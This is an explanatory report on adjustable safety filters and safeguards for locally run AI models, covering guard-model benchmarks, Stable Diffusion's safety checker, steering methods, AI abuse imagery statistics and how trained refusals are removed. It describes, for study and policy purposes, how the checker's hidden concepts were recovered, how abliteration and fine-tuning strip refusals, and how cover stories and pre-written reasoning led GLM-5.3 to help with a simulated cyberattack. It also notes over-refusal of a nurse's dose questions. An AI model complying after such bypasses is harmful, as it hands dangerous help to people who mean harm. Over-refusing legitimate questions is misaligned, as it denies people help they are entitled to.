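The FlexBench results suggest that choosing the right built-in level matters much more than fine-tuning the threshold. On strict prompt filtering, Qwen3Guard scored 82.6 at its strict level without tuning and 58.0 at its loose level. On loose filtering, it scored 66.7 at the loose level and 54.8 at the strict one. Tuning the threshold on labelled examples added less than half a point to the better score in both cases. It helped more on moderate filtering, for which Qwen3Guard has no built-in level, raising the score from 71.4 to 75.2.

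Tuning can also lower a filter's score. For moderate filtering of answers, WildGuard scored 77.5 with its ordinary verdicts but 54.5 with its tuned threshold, which is again the same score it would get by blocking everything. BingoGuard, which outputs severity levels, dropped from 79.1 to 72.5 on prompts at the moderate level. Both results are based on hundreds of examples with professional labels.

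A home user would have far fewer harmful examples to work with. In a household where 2% of requests are harmful, someone would have to label 500 requests to find 10 harmful ones. If the filter caught 8 of those 10, the true share it catches could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 94%. The user could write extra harmful examples, but then the share of harmful requests in the sample would no longer match ordinary use.

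False alarms are much easier to measure than misses, because nearly every request is acceptable. The nurse could run 100 of her past questions through a filter and see within minutes how many it blocks at each level. A parent could do the same with homework questions, but would learn little about what the filter misses.

For a filter like FlexGuard, the suggested thresholds are a reasonable starting point. They require no labelled examples and averaged 80.3 on prompts and 78.7 on answers, about a point and a half below the tuned thresholds. The gap may be small partly because FlexGuard and FlexBench share a rubric.

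In all of these studies, researchers set the thresholds and decided which texts each level should block, and no ordinary people chose a level. The scores therefore measure how well a filter can work once someone has chosen the level that fits their wishes, but not how often a parent would choose that level.

There is even less evidence on adjustable thresholds for some products. Wang and Li report a single score for OpenGuardrails on each test set and do not compare its "low", "medium" and "high" settings.

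### Guard models small enough for a laptop

In English, the smallest Qwen3Guard model does almost as well as the largest on its developer's tests. With the better level chosen for each test set, the version with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 88.1 on prompts and 82.0 on answers, while the 8-billion version averaged 90.0 and 83.9.

Other developers had less success with small models. Ding and colleagues found that FlexGuard performed noticeably worse, especially on prompts, when they built it on a model with 4 billion parameters instead of 8 billion. Wang and Li, who have a larger model to promote, report that guard models of 4 billion parameters or fewer handle ambiguous wording poorly and give unstable confidence scores. Unstable scores would matter a lot for an adjustable filter, because a small model might give good verdicts at its built-in levels and still respond unpredictably when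 someone moves a threshold.

The memory a guard model needs can be estimated from its size. Weights usually take two bytes per parameter, or about half a byte after heavy quantization:

| Parameters | Ordinary weights | Heavily quantized |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.2 GB | 0.3 GB |
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |

The laptop also needs some memory for the text being checked, and it has to hold the answering model too. An 8-billion-parameter guard model could take up as much memory as the model it checks. Wang and Li say that quantizing their 14-billion-parameter model cut its memory use by a factor of 4.2 and its delay by a factor of 3.7, while keeping over 98% of its accuracy on tests. By the same estimate, its memory use would fall from about 28 GB to under 7 GB, which is still a lot for an ordinary laptop.

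Delay depends largely on how much the guard model writes. Wang and Li report that 95% of checks finish within 275 milliseconds, but their system is meant for company servers. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) found in *LPG* that guard models that write out their reasoning, as FlexGuard does, were more than ten times slower than those that don't. If a laptop produced 20 tokens a second, a modest speed assumed here for illustration, 300 tokens of reasoning would add 15 seconds to every check. None of these studies measured the delay on a laptop, and Ding and colleagues ran their experiments on eight data-centre processors with 96 GB of memory each.

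### Languages other than English

The same setting can block very different amounts in different languages. The Qwen team tested its models on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts with much coarse and insulting language. These are the F1 scores for the 8-billion version:

| Language | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| English | 92.1 | 74.8 |
| Spanish | 88.9 | 77.4 |
| Japanese | 91.3 | 53.9 |
| Arabic | 88.4 | 43.5 |

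At the strict level, the scores for the four languages are within four points of each other. At the loose level, the model apparently treats much more of the Arabic and Japanese material as merely controversial and lets it through. A bilingual family that chose the loose level after trying it in English would get a much weaker filter in Arabic. The effect nearly disappears for answers. On a different test set, the Arabic scores were 77.2 at strict and 77.5 at loose.

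Wang and Li's comparison table doesn't show this problem. It lists a score of 88.1 for Arabic on RTP-LX at Qwen3Guard-8B's loose level, but the model's developer reports 43.5. The developer's figure is more reliable, since Wang and Li were comparing their product with published results.

Small models also lose more accuracy outside English. At the strict level, the 0.6-billion-parameter version scored 2 points below the 8-billion one in English, but 13 below in Arabic and 12 below on average across 30 less common languages.

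Even these figures may be too favourable for everyday Arabic. Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SalamahBench* that people mostly speak and type in regional varieties, while safety tests often use only formal standard Arabic. They also note that Arabic speakers may refer to mental health indirectly, which can cause both misses and false alarms. They tested Arabic answering models on 8,270 harmful prompts, each in standard Arabic and five regional varieties, and found that a model's safety in standard Arabic didn't predict how its safety would change in the regional varieties.

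The program used to translate one earlier Arabic test set refused to translate some of the harmful prompts, which made the test milder. Abdelnasser and colleagues dropped a category for professional advice, including medical advice, because an answer there may count as safe if it tells the reader to see a professional, and current guard models can't judge this reliably. A filter would have to make the same kind of judgement about a careful answer to the paracetamol question.

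### Changing a written policy

A filter that takes a written policy should change its verdicts when the rules change, but not when only the wording does. Weng, Feng and Xie tested four inexpensive hosted models for both behaviors in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026). The models read records of AI agents' actions and judged them safe or unsafe.

The models flagged less content under a more lenient policy, as intended. The strict and lenient policies covered the same risks but differed in phrases such as "any violation" and "clear and significant violations". Switching to the lenient policy changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the model, and all but one of the changes went from unsafe to safe. The stepwise rewrites that Jiang and colleagues tried had less consistent effects, perhaps because they also changed what the policy allowed. A home user who wants a looser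 filter might therefore get better results by changing only how serious a violation must be.

Harmless edits also changed some verdicts. The researchers had three people confirm that each rewrite kept the policy's meaning, and subtracted the changes that occur when a model judges the same text again. After that subtraction, moving the exceptions from the middle of the policy to the front changed 6% to 9% of verdicts for three of the four models. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers changed 2.5% to 10.5%, before subtraction. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no changes beyond those from repeated judging when only the wording was different. These were general-purpose models on company servers, and a small guard model at home could behave differently.

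Deleting a rule worked less reliably in tests by Li and colleagues. They took examples that broke a rule and removed that rule from the policy, so that the right verdict became "safe". *DynaGuard* (2025) introduced a guard model for user-written rules, but its 8-billion-parameter version switched to "safe" in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model half that size, switched in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned first. Shuffling the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%.

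Li and colleagues were promoting their own guard model, and a model that follows deletions from its policy isn't necessarily a good filter. With the full policy in place, Qwen3-4B had an F1 of 27 without reasoning, compared with 57 for DynaGuard. Still, the deletion result fits what Jiang and colleagues saw when they deleted categories from their own model's list.

The nurse's alternative, a rule that permits questions about doses, works as an exception to the other rules. *SafePyramid* tests policies with and without exceptions on 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies averaging about 20 rules. The filter has to name every rule that a conversation breaks and no others. The best model, GPT-5.5, did this in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some rules had exceptions or applied only under certain conditions, and 12.9% when the policy also used invented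 concepts that couldn't have been in its training data.

That standard is much stricter than a home filter needs. A model that judged each of 20 independent rules correctly 97% of the time would get the whole set right in only about 54% of cases, but a family's policy might have only three or four rules. A filter can also block the right text while naming the wrong rule. Still, the drop from 54.0% to 35.3% suggests that exceptions are hard even for a model far too large for a laptop.

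Extra training on written policies helps a small guard model mainly with policies like the ones it trained on. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a 0.6-billion-parameter guard model whose score on one policy test rose from 64.8 to 70.3 after training on examples from the same source as the test. Its scores on two other tests barely changed. A parent who writes unusual rules for a small model can't assume that it will follow them.

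## What happened when image generators shipped with filters that users could change?

In August 2022, Stability AI let anyone download Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. It came with an external filter called the safety checker. No provider controlled how people used the filter, so the release tested what people do when they can change a filter on their own computers, which accuracy scores can't measure.

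The checker was added to the code only three days before the model's public release, according to *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022). Stability AI had first announced a controlled release for researchers, then released the model to everyone 12 days later.

### Seventeen hidden concepts

The checker examined only the finished picture, not the user's request. It used CLIP, a model OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns a picture or a piece of text into an embedding, in this case a list of 768 numbers. A picture and a caption that fits it get similar embeddings.

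The checker's code contained the embeddings of 17 words or phrases that its developers considered unsafe. It compared each new picture with all 17, using a measure called cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a is the picture's embedding and b is the concept's. The formula multiplies the two embeddings number by number, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the lengths of the two vectors. The answer is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Each concept had its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. If a picture's similarity to any concept exceeded that concept's threshold, the user got a black square instead of the picture.

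Three other "special care" concepts made the checker stricter. If a picture came close to any of them, the program lowered all 17 thresholds by 0.01. For example, a picture with a similarity of 0.185 to a concept whose threshold was 0.19 would normally pass, but it would fail if it also came close to a special care concept.

The checker had an adjustable level, although few users would have known, because they could only find it by reading the code. *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* (Boykis, 2022) reproduces the part of the code where a single number made the whole filter stricter. A comment beside it warned that a higher value would also block more harmless images. Even people who read the code wouldn't know what the filter was looking for, because the developers had published the 17 embeddings without the words they represented.

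Rando and colleagues worked out the words by running a long list of candidates through CLIP and looking for matching embeddings. This took about a minute on a graphics card that anyone could rent for less than a dollar. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came close on the other two. A list they learned of later confirmed the result.

All 17 concepts concerned nudity or sex, and the three special care concepts described children. The checker had no concepts for violence or gore, so it let through the violent pictures the researchers generated, including some of children. The special care rule made no difference, because it could only lower thresholds for sexual content. The checker also missed some sexual pictures, partly because a single embedding summarises the whole picture. The researchers suggest checking the parts of a picture separately.

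The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the list to spare users from reading explicit words. The researchers accept this as a reasonable aim but think the drawbacks of secrecy outweighed it. For example, the makers of a children's drawing app couldn't find out that they needed a separate filter for violence, and a hidden list could also be used to censor things without anyone noticing. The secrecy did little to hinder anyone who had some knowledge of CLIP and a minute to use it.

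### Black squares

The checker also blocked harmless pictures. Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced his name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman". CLIP apparently placed pictures of Trump close to the concept "nsfw" (not safe for work), a link that users could not have guessed. The checker also blocked some abstract images and a picture of dolphins that Boykis wanted for a blog post.

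Rando and colleagues didn't try to measure how often the checker raised false alarms in ordinary use, but these anecdotes show what one was like for the user. A message mentioned potential NSFW content and suggested a different prompt or seed (the number that determines a picture's random starting point). The message didn't identify the concept that had matched, so Boykis could only guess why the dolphins had triggered the checker.

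The software had no setting for allowing one concept or loosening the filter, so someone who kept getting black squares could either keep trying or remove the checker. Because removing it was trivial, even a user who objected to only one kind of false alarm had a strong reason to remove the whole checker.

Some people turned the filters off. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues tried a public image-making website with requests that they knew the filter would block, and the site produced the pictures, apparently without restriction. They concluded that there was "an interest in deactivating this safety measure", but they didn't count how many people had deactivated it or ask why. Plausible reasons include false alarms and wanting the sexual pictures that the filter was built to block.

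It is also unclear how many people had the checker. Boykis writes that the version people could copy and run on their own hardware had no safety filter, but that the version in Hugging Face's popular software library did. Rando and colleagues, however, cite a change that added the checker to the original code.

### Steering the picture while it forms

Schramowski and colleagues proposed changing the picture as the model makes it, instead of judging it afterwards. Their method, Safe Latent Diffusion, uses the way such models work. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes a little of it in each of about 50 steps. At every step the model estimates the noise twice, once with the user's prompt and once without it. The software then exaggerates the difference between the two estimates so that the picture fits the prompt more closely:

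estimate = N(z) + g × [N(z, p) − N(z)]

N is the model's estimate of the noise, z is the unfinished picture, p is the prompt, and g sets how much the prompt counts. Safe Latent Diffusion adds another estimate, N(z, S), where S is a list of unwanted concepts in plain words. The software then steers towards the prompt and away from the list:

estimate = N(z) + g × [N(z, p) − N(z) − μ × (N(z, S) − N(z))]

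The unfinished picture consists of many numbers, and the software does this calculation separately for each. The factor μ decides where to intervene. It is zero wherever N(z, p) − N(z, S) is at or above a threshold λ, so those parts of the picture follow the prompt as usual. Elsewhere it is s × |N(z, p) − N(z, S)|, up to a maximum of 1, where s is the strength. (The published formula has "max" where the paper's own explanation requires "min".)

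As an invented example, suppose that g is 5 and that the estimate for one of these numbers is 0.1 without a prompt, 0.3 with the prompt and 0.4 with the list of unwanted concepts. Ordinary guidance gives 0.1 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.1. Safe Latent Diffusion gives 0.1 + 5 × (0.2 − 0.3) = −0.4, because the prompt was moving the picture in the same direction as the unwanted concepts. If the estimate for the list were 0.2, the weakest setting would leave the result at 1.1, but the strongest setting, which has a much higher λ, would reduce it to 0.6.

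The four settings also differ in when they start. The weak setting waits 15 steps, by which time the model has settled the composition, so it changes only details. The maximum setting starts at once. All but the weak setting also carry part of the correction from one step to the next, which helps remove things that take up much of the picture.

The standard list has 20 concepts, including violence, suicide, nudity, weapons and cruelty. Anyone can read and edit it, which was impossible with the checker's hidden concepts. In bloody pictures, the weak setting usually removes superficial splatters but not severe injuries. In pictures with nudity, the medium setting tends to add something like a bikini, and the two strongest settings add progressively more clothing, such as a dress.

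### How well the settings worked

To test the method, the researchers collected 4,703 prompts that real users had written for Stable Diffusion. They searched a public gallery for 26 keywords and phrases covering seven subjects: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Automated scoring rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, so a filter that looked for bad words in prompts would have missed nearly all of them.

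They made ten pictures for each prompt at each setting. Two image classifiers then checked the pictures, and a picture counted as inappropriate if either classifier flagged it. These are the shares that they flagged:

| Setting | First steps left alone | s | λ | All subjects | Sexual | Violence | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | – | 39% | 35% | 43% | 40% |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29% | 23% | 36% | 27% |
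| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13% | 9% | 17% | 10% |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 9% | 6% | 14% | 7% |

Each stronger setting reduced the share of pictures flagged in every column. The settings may work better than the table suggests, because one of the classifiers often flags harmless pictures. Schramowski and colleagues put the rate of these errors at about the share flagged at the maximum setting. If the classifiers wrongly flagged 9% of harmless pictures at every setting and missed no inappropriate ones, the true shares would be about 33% without steering, 22% at weak, 11% at medium, 4% at strong and almost none at maximum. These are rough estimates, because the real error rate probably varies between settings.

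The prompts came from searches meant to turn up unpleasant pictures, so 39% isn't the rate in everyday use. But ordinary requests could also produce nudity. In another test, the researchers used prompts containing only the word "body" and a country or nationality, covering 50 countries. On average, 35% of the pictures contained explicit nudity, and for Japan more than 75% did. The researchers attribute this to the pictures scraped from the web to train Stable Diffusion. The strong setting lowered the average to about 9% and the figure for Japan to 12%.

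Steering did little damage to ordinary pictures. People who compared pictures made with and without it judged the steered one at least as good in about 63% of cases, and at least as faithful to the prompt in about 60%. An automated measure of realism got somewhat worse as the setting became stronger. Steering also requires three noise estimates per step instead of two, so the main part of the work would take up to 50% longer, which a user with a slow computer would notice.

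### A child, a painter and an offender

A parent setting up an image generator for a child would get more from Safe Latent Diffusion than from the checker, which did nothing about violence or self-harm. Even with Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting, the classifiers flagged 14% of pictures from the violent prompts. Schramowski and colleagues recommend also using the checker where children are involved. The two fail in different ways, so the checker may catch sexual content that Safe Latent Diffusion misses.

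The difference is larger for someone tired of false alarms, such as a painter who wants reference pictures of nudes. The checker gave the painter a black square and no explanation. With Safe Latent Diffusion, the painter can choose the weak setting, which may leave nudity in artistic images alone, or delete the words about nudity from the list and keep those about cruelty. The painter then has much less reason to switch everything off. It is unknown whether people would have kept Safe Latent Diffusion on, because the researchers tested pictures and not how people used the settings over time.

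A drawback of steering is that users are less likely to notice it than the checker's black square. A steered picture looks finished, so the painter may not realise that the software added the dress. Schramowski and colleagues recognise that the technique could be used for censorship and urge anyone who uses it to disclose what it suppresses.

Neither design stops a person who intends harm, because both leave the model's weights unchanged. Safe Latent Diffusion even requires a model that has learned to recognise unwanted content, since it can't steer pictures away from that content otherwise. The Safe Latent Diffusion paper acknowledges that someone could reverse the steering to produce mainly inappropriate pictures.

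### Abuse imagery

The gravest harm from locally run image models is sexual imagery of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a UK organisation that finds such material online and works to remove it, has tracked AI-generated imagery since early 2023. Its latest full report, *Harm without limits* (2026), describes open-source systems as the "tool of choice for offenders" and says they run on the offender's own computer, accept any prompt and have no meaningful moderation.

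The foundation's analysts have seen members of some dark-web communities warn each other against cloud-based models, because a company could keep records and identify them. Some forums ban people who use such models for this purpose. These offenders seem to fear being traced by the provider at least as much as they fear its filters.

The models they use have usually had more changed than the filter. Offenders train small add-on files that alter what a general image model produces, often using pictures of real victims. The training takes little time and an ordinary home computer, and the files are easy to share and work offline. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 such models, including some that reproduce the likeness of identified victims. Casper and colleagues also describe altered open-weight image models as the most common tools for making synthetic abuse imagery,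 but they rely partly on the foundation's earlier work, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, analysts judged 8,029 AI-generated images and videos from 491 reports to be criminal in 2025. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reported that the foundation had assessed 6,310 criminal images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in the whole of 2025.

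The foundation counted 15,036 items over 2024 and 2025, which leaves about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all of them still images. The number of still images therefore fell by about a third in 2025, while the number of videos rose sharply. The foundation thinks new open-source video models "may also have contributed" to the rise. It cautions that its totals depend on where its analysts look and on what the public reports. The totals also exclude material that offenders keep offline or exchange over encrypted networks, so the true amount is probably much larger.

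This is good evidence that offenders prefer models they can run and alter themselves, but much weaker evidence about removed filters. The annual figures classify material by type and severity, not by the program that made it, so no one can tell from them how many images exist because someone switched off a safety checker. Some of the material may come from models that never had a filter, and some from online services, since the foundation also found companion chatbot sites that generated criminal images.

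A better checker also probably wouldn't have stopped the people the foundation describes, because someone prepared to train an add-on model on abuse imagery can remove an external filter. A filter might deter less determined people, who would give up after a few black squares, but the foundation's figures can't show how many of them there are.

### Changing what the model learns

If offenders can remove any filter, the remaining option is to keep the model from learning to make the pictures. Rando and colleagues argued in 2022 that removing sensitive images from the training data would probably prevent more misuse than any output filter. The Internet Watch Foundation similarly says a model that has learned the concepts of children and of sexual activity can combine them unless effective safeguards prevent it.

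Schramowski and colleagues oppose removing all such images, because their method relies on the model's knowledge of what to avoid to steer it away from them. Removing the images leaves less for an offender to exploit, but it also means the painter can't generate nudes by changing a setting. Steering lets the painter choose, but it leaves the offender with a fully capable model.

For Stability AI's next major version, Stable Diffusion 2.0, the developers rigorously filtered nudity and sexual content out of the images used to train the picture-making part of the model, but not out of the data used to train its text encoder, the part that interprets the prompt. When Schramowski and colleagues repeated their country test, the new version produced unrequested nudity less often than the old one, but more often than the old one with steering. The new version with steering produced it least often.

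Stability AI couldn't make people switch to the new version. In late 2025, Stable Diffusion 1.x, which was trained on the unfiltered data, was still on Casper and colleagues' list of models commonly used for deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people). Some users may have kept it to make sexual content, and others because they liked its pictures or already had software that worked with it, but the list doesn't show their reasons.

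Other developers have also filtered their training data, but they disclose little about it. Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports of six families of open image and video models that people had used for deepfakes. Only the reports for FLUX, from the German company Black Forest Labs, and Wan2.x, from Alibaba, mentioned selecting training data for safety. Each gave it one to three sentences. The reports for Stable Diffusion 1.x, Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video didn't mention it, and none of the six discussed training the model to resist tampering. Developers may take precautions without describing them, and the survey covers documents only up to October 2025, so it can't establish what protections the leading open image models of 2026 have. Still, a parent choosing among these six could learn very little about their built-in protections from the developers' reports.

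Even if developers filtered the training data, add-on models could restore some of what they left out. Filtering would still remove the model's built-in ability to produce that content, which matters most for people who would never train anything themselves, such as a child whose innocent request would otherwise produce an unwanted picture.

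## How much work is it to remove a model's trained refusals?

Trained refusals are harder to remove than an image generator's safety checker because they are part of the model's weights, but removing them still takes only minutes for some popular models and a few thousand dollars of computing power for a very large one. People also weaken refusals by accident when they train a model for a harmless purpose.

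### Why refusals are fragile

Refusal training changes a model's behavior far more than its knowledge. The model learns subjects such as pharmacology and programming in pretraining, before the developer trains it to refuse, and refusal training doesn't make it forget them. If someone removes the refusals, the model still has that knowledge.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) gives several reasons why trained refusals are so easy to undo. One is that refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model chooses each token based on the earlier ones, so an answer that opens with an apology will probably continue as a refusal, and one that opens helpfully will probably stay helpful. If the training has changed little beyond the opening, a small change to the opening can decide the whole answer.

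Another explanation is that refusals depend on a small share of the weights, so someone can disable them without changing most of the model. Researchers have described an "elasticity" effect, in which further training quickly pulls a model back towards its behaviour before safety training, because it learned that behaviour from much more text than it saw in safety training. These explanations could all be true at once.

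*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes that a mechanism near the model's output routes harmful requests towards a refusal, and that fine-tuning disrupts this mechanism. The paper argues that this explains why refusals break easily and why people can restore them.

### From fine-tuning to ten minutes

In 2023, Qi and colleagues and other researchers showed that refusals were fragile by fine-tuning models on harmful or harmless examples. Casper and colleagues point out that several experiments of this kind didn't require the weights, because the researchers used services through which companies fine-tune their hosted models for customers. A company that runs such a service can inspect the examples and reject the job. Nobody else can do that when someone trains a model on their own computer, but that person still needs suitable examples and some knowledge of how to train a model.

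Newer methods need less of both. The best known, abliteration, finds what a model's refusals depend on inside the model and edits the weights to remove it. Software can now do this automatically. In May 2026, the Financial Times used such a program to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' republication of the Financial Times report. The altered model answered questions on topics the original had refused to discuss, including one about the lethal dose of a poison.

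The newspaper's test is good evidence that a journalist can now do in minutes what used to be a research project. It probably required more than an ordinary laptop, even though it was done "without specialist hardware". Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters, so even a heavily quantized copy takes up about 35 GB, more memory than most laptops have. The newspaper gave examples but no refusal rate, so the test doesn't establish how often the altered model still refused.

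The maker of one removal program told the newspaper that he had stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. This is his own account, but the newspaper's test makes it plausible. If it's true, a developer can't expect refusals to last even a day after publishing the weights.

Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared older and newer releases from the same model families and found that removing refusals had become harder for some families but not others.

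### What it cost to alter one of the largest open models

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, is far too large for a home computer and unusually good at hacking. In a test of attacks on known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, it produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which the US company Anthropic had released only to selected users because of its hacking abilities, did so in 56.

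Anthropic's researchers removed GLM-5.3's refusals to see how hard it was. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that Zhipu had released the model "without meaningful safeguards". Before the alteration, however, the model's trained refusals led it to decline more than 90% of the requests in standard tests.

The work took about 2,200 GPU hours and cost roughly $4,400, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. A GPU hour is one graphics processor working for one hour, so 64 processors would need about a day and a half. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı* reports that the researchers had never used the method. They were professional AI researchers, though, so this doesn't show that a complete beginner could have done it.

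Some accounts of the case give a much lower cost, $1,200. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, a post on his personal blog, traces this to a footnote in Anthropic's analysis, where Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU hours. Anthropic itself spent $4,400. Both costs work out at $2 an hour, so if the estimate is right, an experienced team could have avoided nearly three-quarters of the computing.

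After the alteration, GLM-5.3 still refused about 3% of the requests in JailbreakBench, 2% in HarmBench and 12% in StrongREJECT, three public collections of harmful requests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives a single refusal rate of 6%, about the average of those three, and a rate of 14% for GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model.

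Either cost is tiny compared with the millions of dollars that, according to The Irish Times, AI companies have spent on safeguards. It is also small compared with the cost of running GLM-5.3, which needs data-centre hardware, so someone who can afford to run the model for long can probably afford to alter it. Running and altering a model that fits on a laptop can both cost almost nothing.

Most people would not need to remove refusals themselves, because thousands of altered models are already available to download. Zhipu said, as cited by Vonk, that it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after announcing the model in August to finish safety testing and strengthen the model. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that several developers then released altered versions within days.

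### Does an attacker need to alter the model?

Anthropic also tested whether GLM-5.3 would help with a cyberattack in a simulated setting. The model refused a direct request, but it complied 64% of the time when the researchers gave it a false cover story and 92% of the time when they wrote the beginning of its reasoning. The altered version complied every time, though with only 50 runs of each kind, its true compliance rate could be as low as about 93%.

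The original model's refusals were therefore already weak against someone who intends harm. If each attempt with the cover story had an independent 64% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would have a 95% chance of working. Altering the weights removes the need to invent a story and retry, which matters more when a program sends hundreds of requests than when a person types one. The 92% result also fits the idea that refusals depend heavily on how a response begins.

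Fasano and colleagues report that these attacks didn't succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison is uneven because, as Vonk points out, customers can't write the beginning of Claude's reasoning or alter its weights. Only the cover story tested both models' training, and the other two results come from the difference between a hosted model and a downloaded one. Anthropic sells hosted models and competes with Zhipu, so there is reason to treat its general argument against weakly protected open models with some care. Its finding that the refusals can be removed is easier to accept, because outside developers had already removed them.

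### What the altered model loses

Removing refusals seems to reduce a model's general ability very little. ITmedia reports that the altered GLM-5.3 did as well as the original on science questions, and that its scores fell by only a few percent on some of the hacking tests. These results cover one model and a few subjects, so they don't rule out larger losses elsewhere. They fit the theory that refusals depend on a small part of the weights.

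The altered model could apparently still recognise dangerous requests. Kumari describes a screenshot from Anthropic in which the model recognised the risks of a harmful instruction and followed it anyway. This is only one example, but it is what we would expect if the routing account is right and the alteration broke the link between recognising danger and refusing.

A nurse whose model keeps refusing questions about doses might want to remove its refusals. The altered model, which users would call "uncensored", would answer her questions and be about as capable as before. But she can't remove only the medical refusals. In the Financial Times' tests, an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 generated code to steal credit card details and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse. Anyone else who used the nurse's computer could ask her model for the same things.

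She also couldn't count on a safety config to restore the refusals she wanted to keep, since the altered Llama model that Zhang and colleagues tested often didn't follow its config. The loss is more serious for someone who has been through a crisis. If they download an uncensored model because it is good at fiction, they also lose the refusal they were relying on in case of another crisis.

### Weakening refusals by accident

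Someone can remove a model's refusals by accident. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning two open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on a collection of school maths problems called GSM8K substantially reduced their safety, although less than training on harmful examples did. The researchers used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computing power because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. LoRA is popular with people who train models on modest hardware, so the experiment is close to what a clinic or a hobbyist would do.

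The arithmetic of fine-tuning explains how maths problems can have this effect. The software adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss:

loss = −average of log P(y | x)

Here x is a question from the training examples, y is the answer the model should learn to give, and P(y | x) is the probability the model currently assigns to that answer. If that probability is 0.5, the loss for the example is 0.69. If it is 0.9, the loss is 0.11. The software averages the loss over all the examples and changes the weights to lower that average.

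The loss formula has no term for refusals, so if the training examples contain no harmful requests, the model can stop refusing such requests without any increase in the loss. A clinic that trains a model on its own notes would see the loss fall steadily and conclude that the training was going well. It would be right that the model was fitting the notes better, but the loss would not show whether the model still refused harmful requests.

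*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* points out that toxicity detectors can find openly harmful training examples but miss harmless ones that can also weaken a model's safety. It cites research that links this damage to how similar the new examples are to the ones used in safety training, and other research that links it to particular features of the new examples' content. A clinic can't easily judge either by reading its notes.

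Quantization and merging also change the weights, so they could weaken refusals too, though the case for this is less direct than for fine-tuning. Quantization rounds the weights without any training. If refusals depend on only a few weights, rounding errors in those could matter more than errors elsewhere, and heavier compression would make the errors larger. Merging combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them. If one of them is an uncensored model, the result may refuse less than the others. A parent who downloads a compressed or merged copy may therefore get a model that behaves differently from the one its developer tested.

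The practical way to find out is to test the copy that will be used. *When Safety Routing Breaks* measures safety by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get unsafe answers. Someone could run the same public set of requests before and after changing a model and compare the two rates. A reliable result takes a fair number of requests. If a model refuses all of 20, its true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as 14%, but if it refuses all of 100, that limit falls to about 3%.

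If the rate has risen, the damage may be reversible. According to the routing account, fine-tuning has disrupted the refusals without erasing them, so further safety training might restore them. That would help a clinic that wants a safe model, but it wouldn't stop someone who removed the refusals on purpose.

### An external filter still works

Removing refusals changes the answering model's weights but leaves a separate filter unchanged, so a guard model that could recognise instructions for making a weapon still can. However, the filter now has to catch much more harmful material, because the answering model no longer stops most of it first.

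In an invented example, a model receives 1,000 harmful requests and refuses 95% of them. A filter checks the 50 answers it gives and catches 80%, so 10 get through. After its trained refusals are removed, the model refuses only 3% of the requests and answers 970. The filter still catches 80%, but 194 answers now get through, nearly 20 times as many. In practice, the filter might catch more than 80% of the additional answers, since many would be responses to blatantly harmful requests.

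If the answering model is what keeps refusing the nurse, a reasonable compromise could be to switch to an uncensored model and keep a filter with a rule that permits questions about doses. She would then have one layer of protection instead of two, so she might need a stricter filter level for everything else, which would bring back some of the false alarms she was trying to avoid.

The filter has to be separate from the answering model. If the model checks its own answers, as in one version of Zhang and colleagues' system, removing its refusals might also affect how it judges those answers, because both tasks use the same weights.

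## How many people run models without safeguards, and what for?

Nobody knows how many people run models without safeguards, and the answer depends on which safeguard is missing. Most people who run a language model at home probably have no external filter, since downloads rarely include one. Trained refusals are missing only if someone deliberately removed them, and that person is rarely the user.

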